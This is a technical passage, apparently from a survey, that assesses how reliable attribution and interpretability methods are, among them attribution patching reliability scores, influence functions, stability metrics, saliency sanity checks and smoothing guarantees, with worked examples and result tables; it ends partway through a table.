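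This is again a worst case. Random noise is typically amplified less, by a factor of 1/(νᵢ√N) with N queries. For the near-duplicates, 2,500 queries would reduce that factor from 50 to 1.

Wang and colleagues call a term distinct enough if νᵢ² is above 0.1, meaning that the other terms can reproduce less than 90% of it. This threshold comes from their decision to accept a tenfold increase in squared sensitivity, although they describe it as theory-calibrated. In the known scientific formulas of a standard benchmark, 92.6% of terms pass. In formulas that 15 automatic methods produced and that fit the same benchmark's data reasonably well, an average of only 38.3% pass. So a formula can predict well even when the data hardly determine what each term contributes.

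Their columns contain each term's slopes as well as its values. Even if x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal in every query, their slopes point along different axes. Including the slopes at equal weight raises ν from 0.02 to 0.75 and lowers the sensitivity from 50 to 1.3. An explainer with access to a model's gradients could therefore separate features that it couldn't separate using the outputs alone, provided that the gradients are reliable.

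Wang and colleagues used their measure to guide searches for formulas, which improved the fit on average. This is evidence that the measure helps find good formulas, but not that terms with low ν get wrong attributions.

### Influence functions

Influence functions attribute an output to training examples instead of input features. They estimate how the output f would change if the developers had left one example, z, out of the n in the training set:

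Δf ≈ (1/n) · ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ℓ(z) is the loss on that example, both gradients are with respect to the model's weights, and H is the Hessian of the average training loss. The formula comes from a linear approximation. Removing the example unbalances the gradients that kept the weights in place, and H⁻¹ converts that imbalance into a change in the weights.

In a large network, many combinations of weights can change with almost no effect on the loss, because one weight can compensate for another. This makes H nearly singular, for the same reason as the matrix with two near-identical features. In a direction where the curvature is 0.0004, H⁻¹ multiplies the gradients' contribution by 2,500. Training also usually stops before it reaches an exact minimum, so some curvatures may be negative.

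Programs therefore replace H with H + λI, a step called damping, which is the same remedy as regularisation. With λ = 0.001, the factor of 2,500 drops to 714, and with λ = 0.01 it drops to 96. The factors for high-curvature directions hardly change, so the choice of λ can alter the ranking of the training examples as well as their scores.

Damping also changes what the score means. A damped score estimates the effect of removing the example and retraining with a penalty for moving the weights away from their current values. Two scores with different damping can therefore disagree even when both are accurate, as can integrated gradients computed from different baselines.

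## Can a sensitivity score pick out the attributions that are wrong?

A sensitivity score is a useful test only if attributions with high scores are wrong more often than the rest. Checking this requires a separate measurement of the error, which is unavailable for most attribution methods. Attribution patching is an exception, because activation patching gives the exact value that attribution patching estimates. Zhang and Wang used this to test a score based on curvature, and their test is the most direct evidence on the question.

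### A reliability score for attribution patching

Zhang and Wang take the second-order part of attribution patching's error, ½ δᵀHδ, and divide its size by that of the estimate, Δ̂. The result is their reliability score (despite the name, a high score is bad):

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

If the remainder of the error is small, R is the error as a fraction of the estimate. At R = 0.05 the estimate is about 5% off, and at R = 1 the error is as large as the estimate. The denominator is the estimate because the true effect, though a more natural choice, is unknown until the component is patched.

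Suppose a component puts out two numbers and the rest of the network multiplies them, so M = a₁a₂. The patch moves the activation from (1, 1) to (2, 3), which makes δ = (1, 2). The gradient at the start is (1, 1), so the estimate is 1 + 2 = 3, but the output really rises from 1 to 6, by 5. To find the second-order term, a program doesn't need to build the Hessian, which has n² entries for an activation of n numbers. It needs only the Hessian-vector product Hδ:

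1. Compute the gradient, (a₂, a₁), and keep a record of how it depends on the activation.
2. Take its dot product with δ, which gives the single number a₂ + 2a₁.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to the activation. The result, (2, 1), is Hδ.
4. Take the dot product with δ again. This gives 4, and half of it is 2.

The score is therefore 2/3. Adding the 2 to the estimate gives 5, which is exactly right because this M has no third-order terms.

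An analyst screens every component with attribution patching, flags those whose score is above a threshold such as 0.3, and corrects the flagged ones by adding the second-order term.

The Hessian here has to cover everything between the component and the output. Using only the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function would take less compute, but Zhang and Wang found that this local curvature was 2 to 66 times smaller than the network's and almost uncorrelated with it (correlation 0.04). Using the local curvature to correct estimates produced errors above 750%.

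One example comes from GPT-2 Small and the task with Michael and Jessica. Head L4H11, which detects repeated names, has a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest in the model. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The second-order term is 0.230, so the sensitivity score is 0.230/0.174 = 1.32, far above the threshold. Adding this term to the estimate moved the head up to 12th, but the corrected effect of 0.404 is still only about half of the true one. The score correctly flagged the original estimate as unreliable, but the actual error was 3.4 times the estimate, more than twice what the score indicated.

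### How well does it find the bad estimates?

Zhang and Wang compared the score with the true relative error for 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M, covering both attention heads and neurons, and found a rank correlation of 0.48. They then counted an estimate as bad if its relative error was above 50%. The probability that a randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen good one (the AUC) was 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

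At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the estimates. Its recall was 89%, meaning that it caught 89% of the bad ones, and its precision was 36%, meaning that 36% of the flagged ones were bad. These figures imply how common bad estimates were:

0.36 × 0.40 / 0.89 ≈ 0.16

Out of 1,000 estimates, about 162 were bad. The threshold flagged 400 estimates, of which 144 were bad and 256 were fine, and missed 18 bad ones. Only 3% of the 600 unflagged estimates were bad, compared with 16% overall, so a low score is fairly good evidence that an estimate is sound. A high score is weak evidence that an estimate is bad, since nearly two thirds of the flagged estimates were fine.

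The AUC of 0.70 is lower than it should be, given those counts. The threshold flagged 89% of the bad estimates and 31% of the good ones. The flag alone, with ties broken at random, would give an AUC of (0.89 + 0.69)/2 = 0.79. If both figures describe the same estimates, the full score must have ordered estimates within the flagged and unflagged groups worse than chance on balance, and a score of 3 was no stronger a sign of a bad estimate than a score of 0.5.

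An analyst could also get part of this result without the score, just by knowing which components are neurons. In Zhang and Wang's broader tests on Pythia-410M, the median error was 4% for attention heads but 35% for neurons patched before their activation function. If the two kinds are pooled, a score can look informative simply because it tends to be higher for neurons.

The threshold doesn't carry over well between settings. In another analysis of the same model, a threshold of 0.3 flagged only 7% of components, compared with 15% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19% in Gemma-2-2B. Correcting the flagged components reduced the median error by 10%, 24% and 30%, respectively.

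Another result seems much more favourable. Zhang and Wang sorted the components into quarters by the size of the patch, ‖δ‖, and separately by the size of the true effect. In the upper three quarters of both, the AUC was above 0.97 for every model.

The two results can both be right. Suppose 57% of the bad estimates were in the lowest quarter, where the score was no better than chance at finding them, and the other 43% were found at an AUC of 0.97. The overall figure would then be 0.57 × 0.5 + 0.43 × 0.97, or about 0.70. Bad relative errors plausibly concentrate in components with tiny effects, which matter least to someone looking for important parts of a model. An analyst can also check the size of each patch in advance and ignore the scores of the smallest ones, but can't sort components by true effect without making the measurement that the score is meant to avoid.

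The score divides the second-order term by the estimate the analyst sees, so it grows as that estimate approaches zero. If two components both have an estimate of 0.001, and their second-order terms are 0.002 and 0.5, their scores are 2 and 500. Both exceed a threshold of 0.3 and are flagged. The first component is unimportant whether or not its estimate is wrong, while the second may be a major component that cancellation has hidden. The absolute size of the second-order term distinguishes them, but the ratio at that threshold doesn't. Zhang and Wang recommend absolute error bounds for such cases.

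*A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests a quantity closely related to the score. The post is about steering, which means adding a multiple of some direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It derives a safe radius, the largest multiple for which the second- and third-order terms stay below a chosen fraction of the first-order term. Without the third-order term, and with δ as the direction, the radius is that fraction divided by R. In eight models, the predicted radius correlated moderately with the measured one (0.49 to 0.80), counting only the examples where the measurement gave a clear answer.

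### When the correction fails

The table gives the errors that Zhang and Wang found before and after correction. They averaged the absolute errors of the scores for the five components with the largest true effects, then divided by the range of the true effects. The tasks are naming the right person, completing a year with a later one, and completing a fact. The five-step version splits the patch into five equal parts and recomputes the gradient and second-order term at the start of each.

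| Model | Task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-2 Small | Years | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Pythia-410M | Names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Pythia-410M | Years | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% |
| Pythia-410M | Facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Facts | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% |
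| Gemma-2-2B | Names | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Years | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On the name task, applying the correction in one step more than doubled Pythia-410M's error. The patches there are so large that the curvature at the starting point poorly predicts the curvature further along. The same problem occurs with M = eᵃ when a patch moves a from 0 to −3. The slope is 1, so the estimate is −3, and the second-order term is ½ × 9 = 4.5. The corrected value is +1.5, but the true change is −0.95, so the correction increases the error and reverses the sign. Applying the correction over five equal steps gives −0.88.

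The score in this example is 1.5. At that level, the second-order term is larger than the first-order term, so there is little reason to expect the third-order term to be small. A one-step correction is therefore least trustworthy for the components that most need correcting. A high score can still flag wrong attributions. In Pythia-410M, the scores on the name task were highest in layers 11 to 15, where the errors were also largest.

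Zhang and Wang also derive a limit on the remainder. If the Hessian changes by at most L per unit of distance along the patch, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6. They estimated L from three points on each path, and the actual remainder was within the limit in 82% of cases for GPT-2 Small and 95% for Gemma-2-2B. Three points can miss the place where the Hessian changes fastest, which may explain the exceptions.

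The errors on the fact task are harder to understand. Neither five steps nor integrated gradients applied to one head at a time with ten points reduced them much. The two methods' errors were within half a percentage point of each other in all three of the smaller models (64.4% and 63.9% in Pythia-410M, for instance). With enough points, both methods should converge on the exact patching effect, but here they seem to have converged on something else. On Pythia-410M's name task, increasing the number of points from 10 to 35 raised the error of integrated gradients from 17.3% to 18.5%.

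The output may change too abruptly along the path for a few dozen points to capture. Or the reference measurement and the estimates may differ in some way unrelated to curvature, such as which positions in the text the patch covers. In that case, no score based on the Hessian could detect the error.

The score also doesn't detect rounding error. Its numerator and denominator both come from gradients, which Zhang and Wang kept in fp32. With bf16 gradients like those Lee measured in the lower layers of Gemma-4, the score and the estimate would both come from the same corrupted numbers, so a low score would not be evidence that the estimate is reliable.

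### Is the score worth its cost?

The reliability score of a component is the size of its correction divided by its estimate. Computing the scores therefore already produces the corrections, which could be added to every component with no further computation. This undermines the case for correcting only the flagged ones. Zhang and Wang report that selective correction on GPT-2 Small's name task, with a threshold of 0.1, achieved 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the computation. That 28% appears to leave out the computation needed for the scores. Flagging would save time if the next step were slower, such as the five-step correction.

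Zhang and Wang do describe a way to treat all components at once, with a single Hessian-vector product for the whole model. But that product also contains the interactions between components. For component i, it gives

δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, summed over all other components j

and only the first term belongs in the score. One can isolate it by giving each δⱼ a random sign and averaging over many products, since the interactions then average out. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, looked at how much averaging this takes. With all 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B, the noise from interactions in one product was typically 77 times the wanted term. Reducing it to the size of the term would take 77², or about 6,000, products, so it would be cheaper to do the 1,152 heads one by one.

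Exact patching can be even faster. Zhang and colleagues timed both methods on layers of Gemma-2-9B, each with 14,336 neurons. On the name task, patching every neuron in a layer took 125 seconds, or about 9 milliseconds each. Second-order corrections for 256 neurons took 18.4 seconds more than attribution patching alone, or 72 milliseconds each. The gap was wider on two other tasks. Across all three, computing a neuron's correction, and hence its reliability score, took 8 to 19 times as long as measuring its true effect. The ratio depends on the hardware and on how well a program batches its runs. In this setting, though, it makes no sense to compute the score to decide whether to patch a neuron.

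They observe that many of the errors on any one prompt have the same sign, and propose a way to use exact measurements that takes less compute. Their program patches 64 neurons chosen to represent the whole layer, takes the median error, and adds it to the estimate of every unmeasured neuron. It uses another 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this gave errors 17 to 26% lower than patching only the neurons with the largest estimates for the same amount of time. It was also faster and more accurate than second-order correction of 256 neurons, but the neurons in that comparison were chosen by the size of their estimates, so it didn't test the reliability score.

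The average error on Gemma-2-9B was only about 1% of the total effect, small enough for rounding to matter in the exact measurements, which used fp32. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the final outputs in 64-bit arithmetic, the improvement on the name task shrank from 17% to 10%, so part of what had looked like approximation error was rounding error in the fp32 measurements.

Zhang and colleagues also tested curvature more strictly as a warning sign, on two models and three tasks. They used noisy curvature estimates from 50 prompts, together with the size of each head's attribution, to predict which heads would have the largest errors on new prompts. They then measured those heads exactly and compared the remaining error with that of the obvious alternative, measuring the heads with the largest estimated attributions. Both methods used the same total compute, projected over 10,000 prompts.

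With 128 measurements per prompt, the curvature method left 12 to 35% less error in all six cases. With 16, it left anywhere from 17% less error to 39% more. Large estimates often have large errors because they are large, so an analyst with time for only a few checks does reasonably well by checking the largest estimates, without a sensitivity score. Zhang and Wang compared their score only with choosing components at random, which is much easier to beat.

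### Scores that compare one explanation with another

Most attribution methods have no exact answer to compare with, so other scores measure how much an explanation changes when it is recomputed after a perturbation.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, change the input. If e and e′ are the explanations of x and of a nearby input x′ with the same predicted label, their relative input stability is the largest value of

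‖(e − e′)/e‖ / ‖(x − x′)/x‖

over the inputs x′ tried, where the divisions inside the norms apply to each entry separately. A small constant keeps the denominator away from zero. This is a relative condition number found by trial and error. Unlike Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's L̂, it doesn't depend on the units of the scores. It is likely to be an underestimate, since the 50 random perturbations that Agarwal and colleagues tried for each input will usually miss the worst direction.

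Dividing entry by entry means that one irrelevant feature with a score near zero can determine the result. If an explanation goes from (5, 0.001) to (5, 0.003), the vector moves by 0.04% of its length, but the numerator is 2, a change of 200%.

Two variants replace the change in the input with the change in a hidden layer or in the logits. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an explanation should change when the model reaches the same answer in a different way, so it is fairer to compare that change with the change inside the model. Of the four sources of change, these variants try to account for real changes in the model's computation.

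They compared seven methods, one of which assigned scores at random, on 100 inputs from each of three datasets about credit, bail and income. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable by both variants. They checked the scores only against a theorem that bounds the input version by a multiple of the hidden-layer version. No case violated the bound, which confirms the algebra but does not show whether unstable explanations were wrong.

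The Explanation Reliability Index of Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, covers more kinds of change. It averages the distance between the old explanation and the new ones, calls this the drift, and converts it to a number between 0 and 1:

index = 1 / (1 + drift)

Versions of the index measure drift after adding noise to the input, adding a redundant feature, moving to a later version of the model during training, shifting the distribution of the data, or moving to the next time step. Unlike a condition number, the index doesn't divide by the size of the change, so halving the noise improves the index. If drift is measured with an ordinary distance, the index also depends on the units of the attribution scores. A drift of 0.25 gives an index of 0.8, but multiplying all the scores by ten makes the drift 2.5 and the index 0.29.

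Sengupta and colleagues compared the index with a known answer. They generated data in which two features caused the outcome and a third was noise, then scored seven methods. Ranking the methods by their index under input noise gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much of their attribution fell on the causes, with integrated gradients at the top and random scores at the bottom. This is encouraging, but it compares methods rather than individual explanations, so a user can't tell from it which of a method's explanations to distrust. The causes in the data are also only a proxy for what the model computes.

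The results on real data are less encouraging. For brain recordings, the drift between time steps was 0.004 for random scores, 0.012 for SHAP and 0.024 for integrated gradients, so random scores ranked as the most reliable of the three by the index. The same was true for data on human activity and electricity demand. One of the published drifts is −0.29, but a distance can't be negative, so some of the figures need checking before they are relied on.

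Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, change nothing at all. They run a randomised method such as LIME or KernelSHAP 50 times on the same input and model, and ask whether the features' scores overlap. If p and q are the distributions of two features' scores over the runs, their separation is

d = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if every pair among its top k features has a separation of at least some threshold (0.9 in most of the tests), and k is the largest number for which this holds.

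For bell-shaped distributions with the same standard deviation σ, a separation of 0.9 means that the average scores are about 2.7σ apart. Two features this far apart would swap places in about 3% of runs. This makes k-stability easy to interpret, because it shows how far down the list a user can read before the order is due to chance. It also isolates sampling from the other three sources of change, which neither previous score does when the method being tested is randomised.

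However, k detects nothing else. A method with no random element, like attribution patching, gives the same scores every time, so it reaches the maximum k as long as no two scores are equal, however large its approximation error. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that even a completely unfaithful method can reach the maximum. They used artificial data with known importances to check that k falls when the true importances are closer together, but they did not test whether a low k predicts a wrong score.

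A fourth approach changes the model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, takes several models that make the same prediction for an input and computes SHAP values for each. The agreement score is the average rank correlation between their SHAP values over all pairs of models. If three models have pairwise correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the score is 0.6.

The tests covered 24 datasets, with four kinds of tree-based model and one linear model. For inputs on which all five models agreed on the prediction, 35% of the pairs of explanations had a rank correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between explanations from two tree-based models and 0.42 between those from a tree-based model and the linear one. To validate the score, Thackshanaramana computed it from four models and used it to predict whether the fifth would agree with them. The fifth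 agreed 89% of the time when the score was above 0.7 and 34% of the time when it was below 0.5.

So the score predicts agreement well, but agreement between explanations doesn't show whether either is accurate. In one example, a tree-based model and a linear model both rated a defendant as high-risk. The tree-based model's explanation ranked prior convictions first, and the linear model's ranked age first. These explanations can both be exactly right because they describe different models. A low agreement score is a good reason not to present either explanation as the reason the data support, but it gives no reason to think that either is unfaithful to its own model.

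### The cancellation factor as a predictor

None of these studies tests whether the cancellation factor predicts error. Zhang and Wang report a cancellation ratio, but it is computed from the second-order terms of the components they left uncorrected. The ratio is the absolute value of those terms' sum divided by the sum of their absolute values, and it was 0.64, 0.43 and 0.20 in three models. A low ratio is desirable because it means that the errors of different components partly offset each other in the total, but it doesn't indicate which component's estimate is wrong.

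The direct effect ratio of Kramár and colleagues is still the closest thing to a direct test, and it fitted two of the three misses they examined. For rounding error, Salishev and colleagues compared two cancellation factors with measured errors in an image classifier.

The factor does have a simple relationship to the reliability score. Suppose an estimate is a sum of terms tᵢ, such as a component's direct and indirect effects, and the second-order correction to each term is at most a fraction ρ of that term. The total correction is then at most ρ Σ|tᵢ|, which equals ρκ|Δ̂|. Dividing by |Δ̂| gives

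R ≤ ρκ

If curvature changes each term by at most ρ = 5%, the score can exceed 0.3 only if the cancellation factor κ is at least 6. A small factor could therefore rule out a large error, given some idea of ρ, but a large factor shows only that a large error is possible. In the example where terms of 10 and −9.9 left a total of 0.1, κ is 199, so the bound at ρ = 5% is about 10. The actual score could be anywhere from 0 to 10, depending on how the corrections to the two terms combine, and only the second-order calculation or an exact measurement would determine it.

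## Is a stable attribution a correct one?

A program that gave every feature a score of 1, whatever the model and the input, would pass every stability test that perturbs the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's L̂ would be 0 because the scores never change, but they contain no information about the model. The gradient of the linear model f = 3x₁ − 2x₂ is also constant, (3, −2) at every input, yet it describes the model exactly. A stability test gives both explanations the same result because it compares explanations only with each other.

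### Explanations that ignore the model

Nobody would publish constant scores, but an edge detector is almost as uninformative. It picks out the outlines in a photograph without using any model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that edge maps looked strikingly like the output of some popular attribution methods for images. They designed two tests to find methods that depend too little on the model:

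- Replace the trained weights with random ones, either from the top layer downwards or in one layer at a time, and compare the new scores with the old.
- Train a second network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compare its scores with those of a network trained on the right labels.

The scores should change a lot in both tests. Scores from plain gradients did, and so did those from GradCAM, which scores regions of an image using the last convolutional layer. Scores from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed in the first test, even when every layer was random.

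For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation between old and new scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the correlation between the scores' absolute values stayed high, and the shape of a bird was still visible in the maps. Both methods multiply by the input, so with a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero whatever the network's weights. On handwritten digits with a black background, even an untrained network produces a map in the shape of the digit.

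Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that these results depend on the task. If a picture contains only a digit, a random network may respond mostly to the digit, which is also what a trained network should use. Their maps can then be similar and both correct. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks on which the maps should differ. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and in the two-photograph task it highlighted the photograph that determined the label.

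Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues warn against. Still, a few clear examples are enough to show that guided backpropagation isn't independent of the model. They don't show that it is informative on ordinary photographs, where its maps barely changed when the network lost everything it had learned. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but doubt that the tests can do much more than check for that dependence. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass on their tasks, so the result gives no reason to prefer either.

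### When a correct explanation has to jump

Suppose a lender's model approves applicants with a debt ratio below 0.5 if they have savings, and applicants with a ratio of 0.5 or more if they have a salary. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. The baseline is an applicant with no debt, savings or salary.

Suppose an applicant has savings but no salary. At a debt ratio of 0.49, the model approves the loan, and the Shapley values for debt, savings and salary are (0, 1, 0). At 0.51, the model refuses the loan, and the values are (−½, ½, 0). A change of 0.02 in the input moves the vector of scores by 0.71, so L̂ is at least 35. No method that satisfies completeness could avoid a jump here, since the scores must sum to 1 on one side of the threshold and 0 on the other.

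An applicant with both savings and a salary gets the loan on both sides of the threshold. Below it, removing the savings would change the decision and removing the salary wouldn't. Above it, the reverse is true. Scores computed by removing one feature at a time therefore change from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1), although the output stays at 1. A successful attack on an explanation also changes the explanation while leaving the prediction the same, but here both explanations are correct.

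Subhash, Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish a model's sensitivity from that of its explanation in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022). They point out that a limit on L̂ makes explanations insensitive to all small changes, including those that change the prediction. If a developer required L̂ to be at most 10, the first applicant's scores could move by at most 0.2 between the two debt ratios. The sum of the scores could then move by at most 0.35 while the output moves by 1, so at least one of the two explanations would have to miss its correct total by about a third.

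### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad makes an explanation E steadier by averaging it over N copies of the input with random noise gᵢ added:

E_SG(x) = (1/N) · Σ E(x + gᵢ)

The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If E is the gradient and its length never exceeds L, the average of E over infinitely many noisy copies of the input changes by at most about 0.8 L/σ per unit of change in the input. Doubling σ halves this limit.

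For the applicant with savings and a salary, the gradient with respect to savings is 1 below the threshold and 0 above it, while the gradient with respect to salary is 0 below and 1 above. SmoothGrad averages these gradients over noisy copies of the input. With noise of σ = 0.1 and a debt ratio of 0.49, 54% of the copies fall below the threshold, so savings gets a score of 0.54 and salary 0.46. At a debt ratio of 0.51, the scores are reversed. The explanation is now stable, but it makes the model appear to weigh savings and salary about equally, which it doesn't do for any applicant. Averaging also adds sampling error. With 50 copies, the standard error of each score is 0.07, nearly as large as the 0.08 change in each score between the two debt ratios.

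In other cases averaging makes an explanation more accurate. The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) is almost a straight line, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. At x = 0 the slope is 11, which predicts that raising x by 0.1 will raise the output by 1.1, but the actual rise is 0.095. Averaged over noise with σ = 0.01, the slope is 1, which predicts a rise of 0.1. Subhash and colleagues cite several studies in which smoothing made explanations both steadier and more faithful, and ripples like these are a plausible reason. The noise needs to be much wider than the unimportant ripples and much narrower than the important thresholds, but a real network may have both at similar scales.

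SmoothGrad's maps are stable, but they still depend on the model. When Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, the SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and so did the plain gradients.

### Smoothing or retraining the network

Dombrowski and colleagues recommend replacing each ReLU with a softplus of low sharpness β. This limits how much any small change to the input, including an attack, can alter the attribution, but the gradient is then that of a different function. A ReLU neuron with a weighted sum of −1 is off and passes no gradient back. With β = 1, the softplus slope at that point is 0.27, so the neuron's inputs get more than a quarter of the credit they would get from a fully active neuron. With β = 10, the slope is below 0.0001, but the limit on each neuron's curvature is ten times higher. A developer can avoid the mismatch by deploying the softplus network.

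Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, train the network to have a steadier gradient. They argue that readers look mostly at the top few features and that ordinary distance measures can miss changes there. In one example, they compare two explanations produced under attack with the original explanation. The one closer to the original in distance kept only 36% of its top 50 pixels, while the other kept 92%.

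Their method, R2ET, tries to keep the top k features ahead of the rest. Let h be the gap between the scores of a feature in the top k and one outside it. The "thickness" of their ranking is the average gap along straight lines from the input to nearby inputs. Chen and colleagues derive a lower bound for inputs within a distance r:

thickness ≥ h − (r/2) · ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖

Hᵢ and Hⱼ are the two features' rows of the Hessian. With scores of 3 and 2, a radius of 0.1 and a difference of length 10 between the rows, the average gap is at least 0.5. The training objective therefore rewards large gaps and penalises curvature:

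loss = classification loss − λ₁ · Σh + λ₂ · ‖H‖

This is not a guarantee for single inputs. An average gap can be positive even if the order flips at some inputs. The bound uses the Hessian only at the starting point, so it can fail if the curvature changes within the radius.

The table shows the percentage of the top k features that stayed in the top k after an attack on the ranking (k = 8 for the first three datasets and 50 for the others). The first three datasets contain tabular data about people, MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain images, and the last two contain graphs.

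| Dataset | Ordinary training | Softplus | Curvature penalty only | R2ET | R2ET without curvature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6 | 97.4 | 87.1 | 92.1 | 97.5 |
| Bank | 83.0 | 95.4 | 78.4 | 80.4 | 100.0 |
| COMPAS | 84.2 | 99.5 | 82.6 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| MNIST | 59.0 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 85.7 | 82.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 67.3 |
| ADHD | 45.5 | 42.5 | 58.2 | 71.6 | 60.7 |
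| BP | 69.4 | 68.7 | 75.0 | 71.5 | 70.9 |

Softplus worked well on the tabular data but hardly at all on the images and graphs. The curvature penalty worked well on the images and graphs but was slightly worse than ordinary training on the tabular data. So low curvature alone doesn't protect a ranking in which scores are nearly tied. R2ET improved results on six of the seven datasets but made them worse on Bank unless Chen and colleagues dropped the curvature term.

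The figures also depend on the attack. When the attacker maximised the ordinary distance between explanations, the normally trained ADHD network kept 81.1% of its top features instead of 45.5%. The loss in accuracy seems moderate. The only figure Chen and colleagues single out is for the curvature penalty on BP, which gave the classifier an AUC about 4 to 5% lower than a variant of R2ET did.

R2ET has the advantage that the attribution is still the exact gradient of the deployed model, whereas Lee's repair for Gemma-4 made the gradient steadier by leaving out part of it. But R2ET can't help someone who has to explain an existing model, because retraining replaces that model.

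### Guarantees that the prediction will hold

Some guarantees concern the prediction rather than the scores. Xue, Alur and Wong, in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, turn an attribution into a set of important features, such as the top 25%, and blank out the rest. They call the set stable if adding more features never changes the predicted class. In one of their examples, a classifier given only the most important quarter of a goldfish photograph assigned "goldfish" a probability of 96%. Adding one small patch changed the prediction to "axolotl", at 55%.

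Checking every possible addition would take too long, so they change the classifier. The new version averages the old one's outputs over many copies of the input, and each copy keeps any given feature with probability λ. Adding a feature to the explanation can matter only in the copies that keep it, so it moves each class probability by at most λ. The leading class can lose λ while the runner-up gains λ, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2λ per added feature. The prediction is therefore safe for any additions up to

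r = (p₁ − p₂) / 2λ

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities. If they are 0.90 and 0.05 and λ is ¼, then r = 1.7 and any one extra feature is safe. The same formula, with the probabilities for the full input, gives the number of unimportant features that one can safely remove from it.

Since p₁ − p₂ can't exceed 1, r is at most 1/(2λ). The guarantee therefore covers no features when λ is above ½, at most two when λ = ¼, and at most four when λ = ⅛. Xue and colleagues divided each image into 64 patches, so four patches are 6% of the image, and even that guarantee requires the classifier to work from about eight patches at a time. Accuracy fell as λ fell, especially for ResNet50, a convolutional network. The guarantee is also very conservative. When they searched for harmful changes instead of proving that none existed, the prediction often stayed the same with as many as half of the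 patches changed.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, drop the worst case and measure how often the prediction survives. Their stability rate is the share of all possible additions of up to r features that leave the predicted class unchanged. They estimate it from random additions, which works for any classifier and requires no smoothing. For the estimate to be within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of draws must be at least

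N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = δ = 0.05, this is 738 draws. If the aim is only to show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of additions are harmful, 59 draws are enough, provided none of them changes the prediction.

This leaves room for the kind of failure in the goldfish example. Jin and colleagues use images of 196 patches and explanations of 49, which leaves 147 patches to add. If r = 1 and exactly one of those patches flips the prediction, 59 random draws miss it about two thirds of the time. When r = 100, the stability rate covers additions of up to 100 patches, but it almost entirely reflects additions of about 74, because there are far more ways to add that many of the 147 patches than to add a handful.

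In Jin and colleagues' tests on images, explanations from LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than those from gradient-based methods, and all methods beat random selection. The differences were less clear for a language model. Light smoothing, with λ at or above ½, often raised the rate with little loss of accuracy. They prove that smoothing multiplies the gap between their lower bound and 1 by λ, so at λ = ½ a bound of 0.6 becomes 0.8.

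An explanation that includes every feature trivially satisfies both stability guarantees, because there are no features left to add, so the guarantees are informative only for small sets of features. Even then, they show that the set is enough for the prediction, but not that the model relies on it when the rest of the input is present.

### Circuits with proofs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a property closer to faithfulness. They look for a circuit whose output stays within a fixed tolerance of the full model's output for every input in a small region around the given images. To check this, they join the circuit and the model into one network with a shared input and run a verifier, a program that bounds a network's output over a whole region. They start with the full model and try removing one component at a time, leaving it out if the verifier's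 bounds show that the output stays within the tolerance.

These circuits were compared with ones checked only on sample inputs. Components are neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. Each percentage is the share of circuits that stayed within the tolerance throughout the region.

| Dataset | Sampled: components | Sampled: held | Sampled: time | Proved: components | Proved: held | Proved: time |
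|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
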